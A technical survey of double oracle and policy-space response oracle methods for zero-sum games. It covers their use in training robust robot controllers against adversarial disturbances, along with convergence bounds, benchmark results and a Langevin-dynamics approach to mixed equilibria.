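*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the double oracle algorithm for a path-planning problem. A robot has to cross a mapped hall to a goal while an opponent watches for it with sensors that the robot can't detect. If the robot knew where the sensors were, a standard shortest-path algorithm would find its best route. Since it doesn't, it needs a probability distribution over routes, and the opponent needs one over sensor placements. In one example, the sensor could stand in 4 places and face 8 directions, and at equilibrium the opponent put 99% of its probability on 4 of these 32 placements.

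The full game is a matrix with a row for every route and a column for every placement, and it has far too many rows to write down. Double oracle works on a small part of it, the restricted game between the policies found so far. The algorithm needs an oracle for each player, which is a procedure that returns a best response to a given mixed strategy. It starts with one policy per player and repeats three steps.

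1. Solve the restricted game, which gives each player a mixed strategy over its stored policies.
2. Find each player's best response to the other's mixed strategy, searching all policies and not only the stored ones.
3. Add the two responses to the stored policies. If both are already there, stop.

Step 1 is a small linear program. Step 2 is a one-player problem, because the opponent's strategy is fixed while the oracle runs.

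The returns from step 2 also give the exploitability, which measures how far the current pair of strategies is from equilibrium. If step 2 finds no new policy, both best responses are already in the restricted game, where neither player can gain by deviating. The exploitability is therefore zero, and the pair is an equilibrium of the full game. With finitely many policies, this must eventually happen, because every earlier round adds at least one policy.

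In the worst case the algorithm has to add every policy, but it often needs very few. In McMahan and colleagues' test on a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible placements, it took 30 rounds and 18 seconds. Solving the full linear program directly took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer ran short of memory. On their smallest problem, the algorithm took 1.9 seconds and the direct method took 57.

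They point out that the expected cost is the same whether the opponent draws a sensor placement once or redraws it at every step. Costs at different steps add up, and a sensor doesn't change where the robot goes next. A gust does, so the two ways of drawing are not equivalent for the wind, which is a harsher opponent in this respect.

### The wind game in four rounds

In the wind game the return is −(u + w)². At equilibrium, the controller chooses the push u = 0 and the adversary chooses a wind of 1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose double oracle starts with the push u = 1 and the wind w = 1.

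| Round | Stored pushes | Stored winds | Restricted equilibrium | Restricted value | Exploitability | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | u = 1, w = 1 | −4 | 4 | u = −1 |
| 2 | 1, −1 | 1 | u = −1, w = 1 | 0 | 4 | w = −1 |
| 3 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | Both toss a coin | −2 | 1 | u = 0 |
| 4 | 1, −1, 0 | 1, −1 | u = 0, wind tosses a coin | −1 | 0 | Nothing |

The first two rounds are the same as in alternating training. The controller moves to −1 to cancel the wind, and the adversary responds with −1. Alternating training would then send the controller back to u = 1 and repeat the cycle. Double oracle keeps the old wind in the matrix, so u = 1 would cancel the new wind but lose 4 against the old one. The controller's best strategy is to choose between its two stored pushes by a coin toss, for an average payoff of −2.

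In the third round, the wind's direction is set by a coin toss, and the controller's best push in the full game is u = 0, with a return of −1. The controller's current strategy, also a coin toss, has a worst-case expected return of −2, so the exploitability is −1 − (−2) = 1. Once u = 0 is in the matrix, the controller always plays it because it guarantees −1.

The adversary's strategy in the last row is not unique. With u = 0 available, any probability of w = 1 between 1/4 and 3/4 holds the controller to −1 in the restricted game, so the linear program could return any of these. The run ends only if it returns 1/2. At a probability of 1/4, the average wind is −1/2, and the controller can improve by adding u = 1/2. If the solver keeps choosing the lowest allowed probability, the controller adds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, while the exploitability falls from 1/4 to 1/16 to 1/64 and never reaches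 zero. The extra iterations take computing time but don't reduce robustness, since the controller's half of the solution stays at u = 0 throughout.

### Policy-space response oracles

A shortest-path algorithm can't find a walking robot's best response to a mixture of disturbances. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) replaced the exact oracle with reinforcement learning and called the result policy-space response oracles (PSRO). To train a new controller, the program draws one stored adversary at the start of each episode, using the probabilities from the restricted game, and the controller learns as it would in any one-player task. A new adversary learns the same way against stored controllers drawn from the other side of the restricted game.

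Nobody can write down the payoff matrix of such a game either, so PSRO estimates it by simulation. Every stored controller plays multiple episodes against every stored adversary, and the average return for each pair goes into the matrix. With 20 policies on each side the matrix has 400 entries, and adding one policy to each side adds 41 more.

Lanctot and colleagues also let the user choose the meta-strategy solver, which uses the matrix to set the probability of training against each stored policy. If the solver puts all the probability on the latest policy, PSRO becomes alternating training and can cycle. If it gives every stored policy the same probability, PSRO becomes fictitious play. If it computes a Nash equilibrium, PSRO is double oracle with learned responses.

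Preventing cycling therefore requires the solver to use the old adversaries as well as store them. When the solver computes an equilibrium, a controller that has forgotten how to handle an old adversary scores low in that adversary's column of the matrix. The adversary's side then gains by playing the old policy more often, so the next controller trains against it more often. Storing extra copies of an adversary also doesn't change the controller's equilibrium strategy, although it does change the result of training on a uniform draw. If nine stored winds are at 1 and one is at −1, a controller trained on a uniform draw settles at u = −0.8, with a worst case of −3.24. With the pushes 1, −1 and 0 in the matrix, the equilibrium solver puts the controller at 0, with a worst case of −1.

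The equilibrium of a small matrix can be a poor training target because it may give most stored policies zero probability. A new policy then learns to beat two or three opponents and may do badly against the rest. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every stored policy a minimum probability. They tested a parallel version of PSRO on Leduc poker, a two-round game with six cards, and exploitability was lowest when these minimums took up 40% of the total probability. On the same game, PSRO at first reduced exploitability faster than a learned form of fictitious play, but then levelled off at a higher value. They attribute this to PSRO drawing a whole policy before the game starts, whereas good poker needs accurate action probabilities at decisions late in the game.

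### When the best response isn't the best

*Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), gives a mild condition for convergence with learned responses. In a finite game, PSRO with an equilibrium solver eventually reaches an equilibrium if the oracle always has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists.

Gradient training can fail this condition even in the wind game. In the second round, an oracle that starts from the stored wind w = 1 stays there because the gradient is zero, and it misses the best response w = −1. PSRO then stops with an estimated exploitability of 0, when the true value is 4. Starting the search from a random wind avoids this failure here.

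Exploitability measured with a learned opponent is only a lower bound, since a better opponent might do more damage. Bighashdel and colleagues call a result a resource-bounded equilibrium if a search within the available computing budget finds no better response. Errors in the simulated payoffs add to the uncertainty, because the solver may give a policy a high probability based on a few lucky episodes.

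### How many rounds it can take

Even with exact responses, double oracle can be extremely slow. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, prove this with a game in which two players each name a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly 1, and equal numbers tie. The obvious equilibrium is for both players to name n − 1.

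Suppose both players start with 0. The best response to 0 is 1, because it earns 2 points and any larger number earns only 1. In the restricted game with 0 and 1, both players choose 1, and the best response to that is 2. Double oracle adds the numbers in order, one at a time. Until it reaches the largest number, each player can still gain 2 points by naming the next one, so a run that stops halfway is as exploitable as it was at the start.

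This matters because even a small game can have a million policies. Suppose the players write their numbers in binary, one digit per step, without seeing each other's digits. A simulator then needs a number of states proportional to the number of digits, k, while the number of policies is 2ᵏ. With 20 digits, there are about a million policies to go through. Starting from random numbers doesn't help much, because the expected number of rounds still grows in proportion to 2ᵏ.

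Double oracle is slow in this game partly because its oracle is exact. An imperfect oracle that returned any winning number would skip many of the steps, so the bound doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning. The bound also depends on what the players observe. For games in which both players observe the full state, Zhang and Sandholm get an exponential bound only by assuming that the oracle picks the least helpful of several equally good responses. They note that in practice double oracle tends to converge within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games.

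A different solver can't remove the problem in general if it uses only the payoff matrix of the stored policies. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every such solver and every number N, there is a game with N policies on which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all N policies first. Some of these games have an equilibrium in which each player uses a single policy, and a solver with access to the full payoffs would find it within three rounds.

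### Infinitely many policies

The proof that double oracle finishes requires a finite number of policies. A push or a network weight can take infinitely many values, so the proof doesn't apply to most control problems. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) extended the result to closed and bounded strategy sets with continuous payoffs.

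They show that for any ε > 0 the algorithm reaches an exploitability of at most ε after finitely many rounds. Reaching an exact equilibrium may take infinitely many, as it does in the wind game when the solver keeps choosing the lowest allowed odds. Even then the strategies may not converge, because the algorithm can alternate between several best responses. The theorem guarantees only that some subsequence of the strategies converges and that the limit of every convergent subsequence is an equilibrium. It doesn't bound the number of rounds, and it requires exact best responses.

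One of their test games has a solution much like that of the wind game. Both players choose a number between −1 and 1, and the first player's payoff is 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y. In equilibrium the first player always chooses 0.2, while the second chooses 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 otherwise. Double oracle approached the game's value of −0.48 much faster than fictitious play. In another game, double oracle found a mixture of four points, while fictitious play spread its probability over a continuous range with peaks at those four.

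*Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) extends the method to games that are not zero-sum or have more than two players. An and Zhou (2023), in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Game-Theoretic Robot Allocation on Graphs*, use the continuous version to divide teams of robots among contested sites.

### Stopping early without losing ground

Exploitability can rise from one round to the next, which is a problem if the computing budget runs out before the algorithm converges. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give an example with three strategies for each player. The second beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third tie. If both players start with the first strategy, each can gain 1 by switching to the second, so the exploitability is 2. Double oracle adds the second strategy, which both players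 then choose every time. Each can now gain 2 by switching to the third, so the exploitability rises to 4. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) points out that such increases can be arbitrarily large.

This happens because the restricted game includes only stored opponents. Anytime double oracle, proposed by McAleer and colleagues as a remedy, solves two games per round instead of one. In the first, the controller mixes over its stored policies while the adversary may use any policy. In the second, the roles are reversed. Each player thus gets the mixture of its stored policies that is hardest to exploit. In the three-strategy example, this rule plays the first strategy with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, and the exploitability falls from 2 to 4/3.

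It can't rise, for a simple reason. The controller's guarantee in each round is

max over mixtures p of stored controllers of min over all adversaries ω of h(p, ω).

Adding a controller enlarges the set of mixtures, so this maximum stays the same or rises. The same argument applies to the adversary. In the wind game, the exploitability goes 4, 2, 1, 0 instead of 4, 4, 1, 0. The rule also requires the adversary to use even odds in the last round, because only even odds hold an unrestricted controller to −1.

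This makes the problem in step 1 harder, since one side of each game is no longer a short list. The reinforcement learning version, anytime PSRO, handles this by training one opponent continuously against the mixture while adjusting the mixture's probabilities against that opponent. The proof doesn't cover this version because the opponent is never an exact best response. In experiments by McAleer and colleagues, it did better than PSRO and tended not to get worse as training went on.

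Global PSRO, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, changes how PSRO chooses which policy to add. It trains responses to several different mixtures of the stored policies, then estimates how exploitable the best available mixture would be after adding each response. It adds the response with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent it trained to make that estimate. To reduce computation, it uses one network for all the candidate responses, with the mixture as an extra input.

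They compared the methods on a 13-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding card game, giving each the same number of simulator steps. After 154 million steps, the estimated exploitability of the best mixture, averaged over four runs, was 0.046 for Global PSRO, 0.19 for both PSRO with an equilibrium solver and anytime PSRO, and 0.37 for the solver that Lanctot and colleagues had designed to reduce overfitting. In smaller games, choosing among the candidates at random removed much of the gain, so the selection step matters as well as the variety of candidates. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, PSRO with an equilibrium solver did about as well as Global PSRO or slightly better.

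### Learning the probabilities during play

Solving the restricted game requires control over both players. Online double oracle, from Dinh, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Online Double Oracle*, lets one player learn from its own losses against an opponent who may do anything. After each round it multiplies the weight of every stored policy by

exp(−η × loss of that policy in the round),

where η is a learning rate, and it plays each policy in proportion to its weight. When a policy outside the stored set would have done best against the opponent's recent average play, the player adds it and resets all the weights to be equal. If both players do this, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. If the opponent is weak, the player exploits the weakness. Against someone who always plays rock, for example, it learns to play paper, whereas the equilibrium strategy would go on choosing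 all three equally often.

The guarantee bounds regret, the amount by which the player's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. With losses between 0 and 1, the regret after T rounds is at most √(k ln k / 2T), where k is the number of stored policies at the end. The same weighting rule applied to all n policies of the full game has a bound of √(ln n / 2T). The first bound is smaller only if n exceeds kᵏ, which is ten billion for ten stored policies. The number of possible neural network policies is far larger than that. However, the algorithm calls its oracle in every round, and with ten stored policies it takes about 1,150 rounds to bring the bound down to 0.1. That many calls take far more compute when the oracle trains a robot controller than when it looks up a matrix.

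Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, traced part of the cost to the reset, which throws away everything the player has learned about its older policies. They give each new policy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start. This doesn't require replaying the past. A policy's total return over τ rounds is τ times its return against the opponent's average strategy, so one evaluation is enough:

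weight = exp(η × τ × return against the opponent's average strategy).

If the two winds have been equally common over the first 50 rounds of the wind game, the stored pushes 1 and −1 each have an average payoff of −2, and the new push u = 0 has an average of −1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the new push therefore gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of either older push, and the controller immediately plays it 99% of the time. If the weights were instead reset to be equal, the controller would start by playing it a third of the time.

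The new rule improves the bound from order √(k ln k / T) to order √(k / T), but the bound covers only deviations to policies already in the stored sets, and it requires that the total penalty from inserting policies grow no faster than k. Wang and colleagues support this growth requirement with measurements but don't prove it. In Kuhn poker, their method needed about 20 oracle calls to find a set of policies containing a near-exact equilibrium, while the version with resets needed about 55.

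A large initial weight is risky if the history is misleading, so they add a discount β that divides the exponent. Setting β = 1 keeps the full history, while a very large β gives the equal weights of a reset. The choice of β mattered most when the responses were imperfect, as they are in reinforcement learning. When the experimenters replaced a tenth of each response's actions with random ones, the undiscounted method (β = 1) was more exploitable than the version with resets in both Leduc poker and a four-card Goofspiel. With β = 50 it was less exploitable in both games, but they had picked this value after seeing the results.

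## Response oracles applied to controllers under disturbance

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) are usually tested on card games, in which each player has a few legal moves. Robot control is harder because motor commands and disturbances are continuous, and learning a single best response takes millions of simulator steps. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies PSRO to this problem with a method called GRAD (Game-theoretic Response approach for Adversarial Defense), which trains simulated robots against disturbances that change gradually.

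### Temporally coupled disturbances

In most robust reinforcement learning, the adversary can pick any disturbance up to a fixed size at every step, regardless of what it picked before. It can blow hard to the southeast at one step and hard to the northwest at the next. Real wind rarely does this, and a controller that prepares for it may become needlessly cautious. GRAD therefore adds a second limit. If dₜ is the disturbance that the adversary adds at step t, either to what the controller observes or to its motor command, then

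|dₜ| ≤ ε and |dₜ₊₁ − dₜ| ≤ ε̄.

A temporally coupled disturbance has size at most ε and changes by at most ε̄ from one step to the next. Liang and colleagues usually set ε̄ to ε/5, so a full-strength disturbance needs ten steps to reverse. Two disturbances of size ε can differ by at most 2ε, so the limit on change has no effect once ε̄ reaches 2ε.

The standard game also allows every coupled disturbance, so the worst coupled adversary can't do more harm than the worst standard one. This doesn't always hold for trained adversaries. Liang and colleagues attacked a controller from WocaR-PPO, a rival method that prepares for the worst case without training an adversary. As they loosened the limit ε̄ beyond 0.02, the controller's reward went up, so the adversaries with more freedom must have missed stronger attacks that were open to them. The strongest attack that reinforcement learning finds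 can evidently fall well short of the true worst case. Liang and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit makes the search easier, and that a steady push is harder to withstand than pushes that alternate between left and right.

Coupling also makes memory useful to the controller. The adversary's next disturbance depends on its last one, which the controller can't see but may be able to estimate from recent observations. The disturbance changes slowly, so the estimate is still roughly right at the next step. GRAD's networks have an LSTM layer, which retains information from earlier steps, so they could in principle learn to make this estimate.

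### Training against the equilibrium mixtures

GRAD runs PSRO with PPO as the learning algorithm for both players. Each round trains a new controller against the adversary's current equilibrium mixture, then a new adversary against the controller's current mixture. GRAD recomputes the mixtures only after both have finished training, so the new adversary doesn't train against the new controller from the same round. Both disturbance limits start at zero and rise to their full values over the first half of training.

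An adversary that attacks observations has to alter a full set of sensor readings at once. GRAD uses an existing attack, PA-AD, in which a learned policy chooses the direction to push the controller's action and a separate procedure finds a change to the observation that pushes the action that way. When the adversary attacks observations and actions together, one learned direction guides both changes.

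### Results on five simulated robots

Liang and colleagues trained controllers for five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. They ran ten random seeds for each method and reported the controller with the median performance under attack. To test a controller, they froze it and trained new adversaries against it from scratch. The table gives their reported margins over the strongest competing method.

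| Attack on | Standard attacks | Coupled attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | – | 45% on average |
| Actions | 17% on Humanoid | 40% on Humanoid |
| Both | Over 20% on Humanoid | At least 10%, and 30% on several tasks |

GRAD trained only on coupled attacks, so its leads under standard attacks suggest that it didn't merely specialise in the coupled ones. It also performed about as well as the other methods when there was no attack.

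The size of the lead depends heavily on the robot. The table gives the average reward in a further test, where the coupling limit applied to the mean of the last ten disturbances instead of the latest one. The alternating baseline trains one controller and one standard adversary in turn.

| Robot | Alternating training | WocaR-PPO | GRAD | GRAD's lead over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
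| Hopper | 2334 | 2256 | 2869 | 23% |
| Walker2d | 2137 | 2619 | 3134 | 20% |
| HalfCheetah | 3669 | 4228 | 4439 | 5% |
| Ant | 2689 | 3229 | 3617 | 12% |
| Humanoid | 1573 | 2017 | 2736 | 36% |

The error bars in the main results show how much one controller's reward varies over 100 episodes, not how much training runs differ. Reporting the median is fairer than picking the best seed, but it doesn't show how often a run goes badly.

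### How much of the lead comes from the population

Unlike most of its competitors, GRAD trains on coupled attacks and keeps a population. In the tests with attacks on actions, the competitors included controllers from the blended and probabilistic games of Tessler and colleagues, and these controllers had not trained on coupled attacks. GRAD's 40% lead on Humanoid could therefore come from either difference.

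Liang and colleagues compared GRAD, which uses a population, with alternating training against the same coupled attacker. This comparison is informative because it holds the attacker constant. For attacks on observations, GRAD led the strongest competitor by 45% on average, so it beat the alternating baseline by at least that much. For combined attacks, it led by at least 10% on every task.

However, the two methods trained for different numbers of steps. GRAD got 10 million steps on the Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah tasks and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid. The alternating baselines got 2 million or 10 million, depending on the difficulty of the task. The alternating policies may have been cycling, in which case more steps would not have helped much, or they may not have finished learning. Training the alternating baselines for as many steps as GRAD would distinguish these explanations.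 The final rewards can't distinguish them, and Liang and colleagues don't report whether the alternating policies returned to earlier behaviour.

They also changed the robots' physical properties, which neither player could do during training. With a stiffer leg joint, GRAD's Hopper scored 2692, against 2359 for the better version of a method that solves a robust Markov decision process. On the walker with a stiffer foot joint, the scores were almost equal (4204 and 4129). When they restricted an actuator in HalfCheetah's back, GRAD again did better, with 1369 against 1143, but that was less than a quarter of the 6047 its controller had scored on the unaltered robot.

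### GRAD's convergence proof and its cost

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a finite length and the players choose from a fixed number of discrete actions. Suppose the aim is an exploitability below δ. The proof assumes that every learned response comes within δ/4 of the best possible one, and GRAD stops when the two learned responses together gain less than δ/2. A true best response could gain at most δ/4 more for each player, so the exploitability is below

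δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/4 = δ.

GRAD must stop eventually for the same reason as double oracle, since there are only finitely many deterministic policies to add.

The experiments use continuous motor commands, so this proof doesn't cover them. The result of Adam and colleagues for continuous games doesn't cover them either, because it requires exact best responses. Even the weaker assumption of near-best responses is doubtful here, because adversaries with a looser limit did less damage than those with a tighter one.

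Training on one V100 GPU takes about 20 hours for each of the three simpler robots and about 40 hours each for Ant and Humanoid. Training ten seeds on all five tasks therefore takes about 1,400 GPU-hours for one type of attack.

### Leaving out impossible environments

GRAD still needs someone to choose ε, the limit on the adversary's strength, and setting it too high lets the adversary make the task impossible. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) introduced FARR, a method that limits the difficulty of the task instead.

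In FARR the adversary chooses a setting ξ of the simulator, such as the friction or the strength of a wind, and keeps it for the whole episode. A setting is feasible if a controller trained for that setting alone can earn an expected return of at least L, a threshold that the designer picks. The payoff is

- h(θ, ξ), the ordinary return, if ξ is feasible, and
- C, a number larger than any return the controller can earn, if it is not.

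The adversary tries to minimize the payoff, so an infeasible setting is always its worst choice. Lanier and colleagues prove that, if at least one feasible setting exists, every equilibrium of this game is also an equilibrium of the game with the infeasible settings removed. The designer therefore does not have to list the feasible settings.

They illustrate this with a robot that can try to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets without knowing which one holds it. The left cabinet is easy to reach, the middle one is harder and the right one is locked. Suppose trying earns 2, 1 or −1 respectively and not trying earns 0. In the ordinary game, the adversary puts the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns never to try. With L = 1, the locked cabinet is infeasible, so the adversary chooses the middle one and the robot always tries. This is the right behaviour if nobody will ask it to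 open a locked cabinet.

Feasibility is assessed one setting at a time, so the threshold L does not guarantee a return of L. In the obstacle example, where a gust hits the left or the right side, a controller that knows the side can always avoid the gust and lose nothing, so both gusts are feasible at L = 0. A controller that doesn't know the side can guarantee an average return of only −½.

FARR uses PSRO, but its adversary doesn't learn. In each round, FARR trains one new controller against the current mixture of settings and draws three new settings at random. For each new setting, it also trains a separate controller to estimate whether the setting is feasible. The equilibrium solver can choose only among the settings drawn so far. If one setting in a hundred is dangerous enough to matter, it takes about 100 rounds to draw one with 95% probability. Lanier and colleagues acknowledge that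 their random search is a limitation. The separate controller may also fail to learn, in which case a feasible setting looks infeasible and the main controller never trains for it.

### What the feasibility restriction changed

Lanier and colleagues first tested FARR in Lava World, a five-by-five grid with a small platform surrounded by lava. The robot loses 1 point per step until it finds a hidden goal, for up to 20 steps. If it steps into lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends. The ordinary worst-case adversary learns to put the goal in the lava. The controller would then lose 20 points by searching the platform, so it learns to jump into the lava immediately. Domain randomisation produces the same behaviour because most of the grid is lava. FARR with L = −10 rules out the lava goals, and its controller had the best worst-case score on the remaining ones.

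When Lanier and colleagues trained the FARR players simultaneously on this task, without stored policies, the policies cycled and were nearly deterministic most of the time. The worst-case score on feasible goals never rose above −9. The equilibrium requires the adversary to spread its probability over many hidden goals, which a nearly deterministic policy can't do. The version with stored policies also used a different learning algorithm for its controllers, so the stored policies may not explain the whole difference between the two versions.

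They then tested FARR on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. The adversary chooses two numbers that shape a probability distribution, and at every step the simulator draws a new horizontal force on the robot's torso from that distribution. One setting gives an almost constant push in one direction, and another gives violent pushes that switch direction at random. To find which settings were feasible, they trained seven controllers on each of 121 settings, or 847 controllers per robot.

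FARR had the best worst-case reward on feasible settings across the thresholds tested. The ordinary worst-case adversary chose forces so strong that the controller learned nothing useful. Domain randomisation did well in one of the nine combinations of robot and threshold, the Hopper with the highest threshold. A fourth method, in which the adversary looks for settings where the controller falls furthest short of the reward a specialist could get, did well in two.

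All of these methods except domain randomisation used PSRO. The experiments on the three robots therefore show the value of leaving out impossible settings, but they don't test whether a population does better than a single adversary. FARR also trained with the threshold that defined the test, while domain randomisation and the specialist comparison did not. An engineer would have this advantage only if they knew the threshold in advance. Each experiment on a MuJoCo robot took roughly 72 hours.

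Other work deals with excessive disturbances without a population of adversaries. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) trains a controller alongside a single adversary and regulates the ratio of the controller's cost to the disturbance, which is similar to the ratio that H-infinity control bounds. For linear systems, *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) derives conditions under which no robust controller exists, so impossible tasks can be recognised without training. For example, suppose a system has one state, its deviation x from a target, which becomes ax + u + w at each step, where a is at least 1, the push u is at most U and the wind w is at most W. If U is at least aW, the controller can cancel ax whenever the deviation is at most W, so a deviation that starts within W stays there. If U is smaller than aW, the adversary can increase the deviation without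 limit. With a = 1.1, the controller must be able to push at least 10% harder than the wind.

### Falsified traffic data

PSRO has also been useful where the disturbance comes from a human attacker. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) studies attacks on navigation apps, in which the attacker adds false delays to the reported travel times so that drivers choose worse routes. A detector sees the reported times for the last few steps and decides whether to raise an alarm, which stops the attack. PSRO trains the two against each other, starting from an attacker that does nothing and a detector that never raises an alarm.

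Eghtesad and colleagues simulated attacks on two artificial road networks and the network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota. The equilibrium detector did 4%, 34% and 14% better than the best alternative defence, and the equilibrium attacker increased travel time by 19%, 11% and 22% more than the best alternative attack. The differences were highly significant over 64 episodes per method, but the tests measure variation between episodes, not between training runs. Eghtesad and colleagues also didn't try alternating training, so the gains could come simply from learning against an adaptive attacker.

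Eghtesad and colleagues treat the detector's penalty for false alarms as independent of the attacker's behaviour, and so solve the game as if it were zero-sum. But an alarm is false only when no attack is under way, so the penalty depends on when the attacker chooses to attack. The minimum performance that an equilibrium guarantees in a zero-sum game may therefore not fully hold here.

### Drones that chase each other

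Two groups trained quadrotor drones to chase and evade each other, and they disagree about whether training against old opponents helps. Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, used a simplified PSRO that keeps every opponent but computes no equilibrium. In one version, each new policy trains against opponents drawn uniformly from the stored set. In the other, 70% of the probability is uniform and the rest favours opponents that currently win often. Both versions did better overall against learned opponents than training against only the latest one, and forgot less of what they had learned earlier. Each method had three training runs and the same amount of training, about 1.3 billion simulator steps. The policies also worked on real 40-gram drones, in 42 flights, without further training.

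Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, found the opposite in a similar task, where the pursuer tries to keep the evader in view. With equal numbers of training samples, policies trained against the latest opponent had the best average in both roles, ahead of those trained against old opponents drawn uniformly or by priority. Training against the latest opponent did cause forgetting. As training continued, the share of time the pursuer kept one fixed evader in view fell from 0.73 to 0.54 in one run and from 0.71 to 0.43 in another.

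The results may disagree because the groups trained against the latest opponent in different ways. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues froze one drone while the other learned a response, the scheme that cycles in the wind game. Tang and colleagues updated both drones at the same time, so neither had as long to specialise against a fixed opponent. Training against a population also uses part of a fixed budget on opponents that may no longer matter. Tang and colleagues ran only two seeds per method in this comparison, so their ranking could easily change with more runs.

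## Langevin dynamics as a way to sample mixed strategies

Response oracles build a mixed strategy from a short list of policies. *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hsieh, Liu and Cevher, 2018) introduces a method that instead starts from a distribution over all possible network weights and moves it gradually towards equilibrium. The method was designed for generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. Kamalaruban and colleagues adapted it to robust control as MixedNE-LD, short for "mixed Nash equilibrium via Langevin dynamics".

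### Mirror descent on distributions

The return h(θ, ω) is a complicated function of the two networks' weights. Its average over a distribution p of controllers and a distribution q of adversaries is much simpler:

h(p, q) = ∫∫ p(θ) q(ω) h(θ, ω) dθ dω.

The expected payoff is linear in each of p and q when the other is fixed. A linear function is both concave and convex, so the mixed game has the concave-convex structure that gradient methods need, which the game over weights lacks. But p now assigns a density to every possible setting of the weights, which no computer can store.

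Entropic mirror descent is a standard method for such games. With finitely many policies it is the weighting rule of online double oracle, which multiplies each policy's weight by an exponential of its payoff. Hsieh and colleagues extend the rule to continuous weights. With a learning rate κ, each round sets

- new p(θ) ∝ old p(θ) × exp(κ h(θ, q)), and
- new q(ω) ∝ old q(ω) × exp(−κ h(p, ω)),

where ∝ means that the program rescales the result to a total probability of 1.

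In the wind game, with return −(u + w)², suppose both players start with uniform distributions between −1 and 1. The average wind and the average push are both 0, so the controller's density shrinks fastest for large pushes and the adversary's grows fastest for strong winds. With κ = 1, after ten rounds the densities are proportional to exp(−10u²) and exp(10w²). The controller's pushes cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the adversary's density is about 22,000 times as high at either bound as at 0. Against the worst wind, the controller's expected return is now about −1.05, close to the game's value of −1. Neither player has cycled, because neither had to choose between positive and negative actions.

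Hsieh and colleagues prove a convergence rate for the average of the distributions over T rounds. With a suitable κ, its return differs from the value of the game by at most

M√(D₀/T),

where M bounds the size of the returns and D₀ is the relative entropy between the equilibrium and the starting distributions, a measure of how much the starting distributions have to change. A variant called mirror-prox, which makes a trial update before each real one, improves the rate from 1/√T to 1/T if the returns are exact.

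The bound covers only the return, and a pair of strategies can have the equilibrium return without being an equilibrium. In the wind game, u = 0 against w = 1 has the equilibrium return of −1, but its exploitability is 1 because the controller could cancel the wind. The bound also gives no information when the equilibrium puts positive probability on single points, as it does in the wind game, because D₀ is then infinite.

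Applying the proof to narrow distributions around the best responses repairs both weaknesses, but D₀ then grows with the number of weights. A Hopper controller with two layers of 64 units has about 5,100 weights. Confining each weight to 1% of its range adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to D₀, so two such networks give a D₀ of about 47,000. Reducing the error to a tenth of M would then take about 4.7 million rounds, each of which updates two entire distributions.

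*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) applies mirror descent directly to the policy and to an adversarial choice of transition probabilities, rather than to network weights. It proves that, with exact gradients, the error shrinks like 1/T, or exponentially in T with entropy regularisation. When the method has to estimate the gradients from samples, the rate falls to 1/T^(1/3).

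### From distributions to samples

Nobody can store the density p, but a program can draw samples from it. Starting from a uniform distribution and applying the update t times gives

p(θ) ∝ exp(κ Σₛ h(θ, qₛ)), summed over the opponent's distributions in all t rounds so far.

This is a Gibbs distribution, which physicists use to describe a system at a fixed temperature. It is also a soft version of fictitious play. The distribution gives every policy some probability and favours those that would have done well against the opponent's whole history, while fictitious play chooses only the best response to that history.

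Langevin dynamics draws samples from such a distribution using only gradients. To sample from a density proportional to exp(H(θ)), the program repeats

θ ← θ + η∇H(θ) + √(2η) σξ,

where η is a small step size, ξ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each coordinate, and σ = 1. After enough small steps, θ is approximately a random draw from the density. Other values of σ change the density to exp(H(θ)/σ²), so σ² plays the role of a temperature. At σ = 0.01, differences in H count 10,000 times as much, and the samples stay very close to a peak.

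A low-temperature distribution with several peaks is hard to sample with one chain. Suppose the controller in the wind game stays at u = 0. The adversary's density is then proportional to exp(w²/σ²), with peaks at 1 and −1. A chain has to move against the gradient through w = 0 to get from one peak to the other, and the expected waiting time grows roughly like exp(1/σ²). The chain crosses often at σ = 1, but at σ = 0.1 the factor is e¹⁰⁰, so in practice it stays near one peak, as ordinary gradient descent does.

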